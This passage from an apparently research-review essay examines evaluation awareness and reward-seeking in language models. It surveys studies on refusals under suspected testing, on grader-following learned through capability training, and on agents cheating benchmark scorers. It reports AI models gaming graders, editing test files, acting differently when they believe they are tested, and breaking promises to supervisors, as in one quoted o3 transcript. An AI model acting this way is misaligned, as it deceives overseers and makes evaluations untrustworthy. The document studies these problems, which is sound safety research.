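Bharadwaj and Kirk avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same question. For checkpoints throughout OLMo's SFT and RLVR stages, they took the Fortress questions that each checkpoint had answered both with and without a remark about testing, and compared the refusal rates of the two groups of answers. The extra refusals among answers with a remark broadly increased during RLVR but varied a lot between checkpoints. SFT had no clear effect on them.

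This much noise is unsurprising with 100 Fortress questions and eight answers to each. If every answer had a 5% chance of mentioning a test, only about 34 questions would produce both answers that mention one and answers that don't, and most of those would have a single answer that does. The result for each checkpoint would depend on a few dozen such answers. The comparison also can't show whether the mention of a test came before the leaning towards refusal. A model that is already likely to refuse may generate reasons for refusing, such as "this is probably a test".

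Editing the reasoning is a better way to find out whether the remark affects the answer, but the results conflict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Aranguri and Bloom found that the open model Kimi K2.5 refused more often on Fortress because it said it was being tested. It contrasts this with work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted such remarks into open models' reasoning and found only a limited effect on behaviour. Both findings could be right, since the studies used different models and benchmarks.

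In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the connection inside QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model. They identified the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences about being tested and the rest of the same reasoning, then fixed each one at its average level outside those sentences. The model almost stopped mentioning tests when they fixed 5,000 neurons, and it also refused less when they fixed more.

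But refusals fell even on questions where the model hadn't mentioned a test. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. The loss of remarks about tests can't explain this drop, because the model hadn't made any on these questions.

To find out what did cause the fall in refusals, Feng and colleagues added a third condition. They fixed the same neurons but preserved the part of the output that lies along the model's "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that makes it more likely to refuse. The difference between the two interventions showed how much the neurons contribute to refusal directly:

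| Route from the neurons to fewer refusals | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| The reasoning no longer mentions a test | 4–10%, with a margin of error that includes zero |
| The neurons no longer promote refusal directly | 48–57% |
| Less unstated awareness, or other internal changes | 39–47% |

So about half of the fall came from neurons that promote both refusal and talk of tests. Unstated awareness of being tested may account for much of the rest, but the method can't separate it from other internal changes.

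This is a problem for other experiments that suppress awareness and then observe worse behaviour, such as Anthropic's on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hobbhahn thinks the extra misbehaviour is what one would expect if awareness affects how the model acts. But some of the suppressed directions may also have supported refusal directly. Suppressing random features doesn't rule this out, because few of them are likely to be involved in refusing. QwQ-32B is much smaller, though, and the overlap may be weaker in Claude.

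### What the model thinks the test is for

If models optimise for a grader, their behaviour should depend on the kind of test they think they are in. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates models' remarks about safety tests from their remarks about capability tests. The researchers had models continue their reasoning with the remark left in or cut off, and compared the continuations that didn't mention a test again. Leaving in a remark about a safety test raised the refusal rate by 3.94 percentage points. Leaving in a remark about a capability test raised it by 0.77 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

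A model that behaved better under observation should have refused more in both cases. The paper warns that the comparison may be biased, because a model that mentions a test and moves on may differ from one that never mentions one. Test awareness can also make models behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences.

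OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use provides better evidence, because the model's guess about the test could make it behave worse. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published the study on 3 November 2026. Infobae reports that they tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

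In 57.0–83.7% of test attempts, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real cases. If suspecting a test simply made models behave better, they should have respected more warnings in the test than in the real cases.

The models' guesses about what the test was for help explain the results. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the files or web pages an agent reads. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

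A model that expects a prompt-injection test will probably mistake the warning for the planted instruction and think it should ignore it. It then fails because it has guessed the wrong grader. Models that suspect a test therefore get very different results depending on which grader they guess. This fits much better with the idea that models aim at a presumed grader than with the idea that they behave well when watched.

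But wrong guesses probably aren't the whole explanation. If every attempt had succeeded as often as those with the correct guess, the overall rate would have been about 15 points higher. That would close the smallest of the six gaps but less than half of the largest. Even attempts with the correct guess failed nearly 39% of the time. A model that reliably did what it guessed the grader required should have done better, unless it couldn't find a way to finish the task while respecting the warning.

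The guess may also reflect the scenario itself. A warning that looks like malicious text is likely to make a model think of prompt injection, and it has good reason to ignore such text in real work too. In that case, the model would have misjudged the warning rather than tailored its behaviour to a grader. Hsu and Arnesen also acknowledge that they could match tests with real cases only approximately, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions.

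Their figures for real use are also relevant to the shifted prior. GPT-5.2's reasoning contained metagaming about 0.1% of the time in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but in these Codex sessions, models said they were being evaluated in up to 23.5% of cases. The measures differ, and the Codex cases all involved warnings, which may make a model suspicious. Still, if training had taught models that coding tasks are usually artificial, we would expect more false alarms in coding sessions than in ordinary conversations.

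### Telling a model that it is in a test

peralice's tentative experiment changed what the model believed instead of waiting for it to guess. Announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour greatly reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

Because both models received the same announcement, a better ability to spot tests can't directly explain why Fable 5.2 responded more. It seems that either being in a benchmark has more influence on the newer model's behaviour, or the model has learned a different association between the benchmark and what it rewards. But Fable 5.1 may have already been treating the task as a test without the announcement. The announcement would then have added no information, and the small change in Fable 5.1's behaviour would be weak evidence of how awareness of a test affects it.

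The experiment also doesn't separate trying to satisfy a grader from behaving well under observation. The line described the benchmark as being about the agent's behaviour, so a model had reason to stop cheating in either case. A useful control would announce a coding benchmark scored only on passing tests. If Fable 5.2 then cheated as much as before or more, it would be trying to satisfy the presumed grader. If it still cheated less, the announcement would probably be reminding it to behave well.

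The snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained to seek reward also hacked less when researchers presented a coding test as an evaluation of reward hacking. Fable 5.2 responded similarly, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

Information in a prompt may look to a model like part of the test. Højmark and colleagues give an example from an experiment whose prompt described a conflict between what a grader wants and what users want. The model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward this. GPT-5.5 also treated such a conflict as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred. Both models' choices would look loyal to users, though at least the first model was trying to please a grader.

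### Teaching copies of a model opposite beliefs

In experiments published in July 2026, Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs before the test by training checkpoints from o3's capability run on invented documents. These documents look like news articles, company memos and academic papers. They describe what OpenAI's grader rewards but never how an AI model behaves, so the models have no behaviour to copy.

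Suppose the documents say the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, over ordinary loops. If the model uses more comprehensions after training, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or it may use them more just because the documents mentioned them. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences and trained two copies of the model. One copy learned that the grader wants comprehensions and leadership wants loops, and the other learned the reverse.

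Let $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ be how often a copy uses style $f$ when it has learned that the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other authority $D$ wants the opposite. The measure is then

$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

A copy that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always follows the other authority has a gap of −1. If the documents have no effect, the gap is 0. The researchers use log-odds instead of plain rates for their averages across tasks, because a rate already near 0 or 1 has little room to move.

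The researchers used three coding styles and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They trained 36 models for each of four checkpoints, covering six pairs of authorities in two directions for each style. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

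The change was largely specific to the grader, which is some of the best evidence that the run changed what the model aimed at. The late checkpoint was presumably more capable and might have absorbed the documents better, but then it should also have responded more strongly to conflicts between users and leadership, so greater capability alone doesn't easily explain the change. The increase was clear on short Python exercises and on a test about broken promises, but weaker and less certain on two of the other coding evaluations.

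### Honesty and the grader

Because code style is harmless, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. In Broken Promises Coding, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

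| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty thus depended heavily on its prediction of what the grader would reward. In one transcript, it noted that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?", and concluded that an unfinished task would fail the unit tests. It promised not to use the tool, then used it.

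Before it had seen any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the copy that did so 87% of the time, so the documents did not turn an honest model into a liar. The large change was in the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty, which nearly stopped lying. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below where it had started. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty make a model more honest in general, whichever behaviour they say the grader rewards.

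In Log Falsification, the treatment-plant scenario, the grader's preference again made a large difference to the late checkpoint and a small one to the early checkpoint. Both tests are consistent with the model having learned to follow graders during capability training and carried this over to questions of honesty. But the honesty experiment tested the grader only against OpenAI's leadership, so it lacks the comparison with other pairs of authorities that makes the coding results convincing.

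None of this requires the model to recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" to mean acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards. In their blog post on the experiments, they distinguish this from metagaming, because a model can reason about a grader and then ignore or defy it. A reward-seeking model can also follow a grader described in its instructions without thinking about anything outside the scenario.

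The researchers checked their method on copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method always identified whichever of these the copy had been trained to please. But on three other evaluations, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers give several possible reasons, including that the original model already leaned towards the grader and that this copy had learned its role least well.

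Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and the training extensively before the method worked reliably. A small gap in a new model could therefore mean either that the model doesn't follow graders or that the documents didn't work. In complicated environments, models often failed to recall information from the documents. The tasks were mostly short, and the o3 results come from a single training run, so the size of the effect could be quite different on longer tasks or in other runs.

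### Which of these behaviours come from training environments?

The clearest effect of training appears in two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Reinforcement learning rewarded any solution that passed, and the models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on short Python exercises in which the grader preferred either comprehensions or loops. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

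The documents never mentioned test files, so the models must have learned something broader than how to edit them. This comes close to directly testing the second half of the claim, that graded tasks that reward cheating can make a model follow graders in general. But it is an extreme case. Successful reward hacking was very rare in the studied part of the o3 run, so ordinary environments may have a much weaker effect. The original gpt-oss-120b also followed the grader to some extent before this training, and we can't tell why from these experiments.

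Anthropic's results on Claude Fable 5 support an earlier step in the argument, that thinking about graders helps a model earn reward. Højmark and colleagues report that Fable 5's activations distinguish environments that are easy to hack from those that aren't, and this distinction grew during training. When researchers steered against the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, which suggests it was using that representation to score well. But any strong steering might lower performance, so the size of the drop matters less than whether steering against unrelated concepts has the same effect.

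The evidence from refusals is weaker. Bharadwaj and Kirk's comparison follows a single model through training, but noise makes it hard to tell how much of the increase is real. Feng and colleagues also found that OLMo made more remarks about tests after RLVR. They suggest that models learn to anticipate what evaluators reward and become aware of tests as a by-product. They didn't test this idea, and they analysed refusals in detail only in QwQ-32B, for which they had no series of training checkpoints.

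Hsu and Arnesen's study and peralice's experiment examine finished models, so they show how models respond to a suspected or announced test, but not how training produced that response. Fable 5.2 may respond more strongly than Fable 5.1 because of its reinforcement learning, its safety training or its greater capability.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident seemed mainly interested in understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated effort over several days to make the scorer accept cheats. This finding doesn't identify a cause in training, and The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether specific reinforcement-learning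 runs reinforced such behaviour.

More reasoning about graders doesn't always lead to different behaviour either. In one alignment scenario, o3 reasoned more about graders, but its rate of misaligned actions barely changed. Contrastive documents can reveal a dependence on the grader that isn't visible in such a rate. A model that already believes finishing the task earns reward can become much more inclined to do what the grader rewards and still break its promises just as often.

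The claim that training on artificial tasks makes models behave differently in tests than in real use is still largely an inference. Højmark and colleagues changed what the grader rewards, but not whether the model thought there was a grader. A model that assumes it is always graded might do what it thinks the grader rewards even in real use, and its test results would then be a fairly good guide to its behaviour there. Researchers could test this by using contrastive documents to teach one copy of a model that a certain kind of coding session is never graded and another copy that it always is. If the difference in behaviour between the two copies were much larger for a late checkpoint than for an early one, this would be direct evidence that the training had taught the model to game evaluations.
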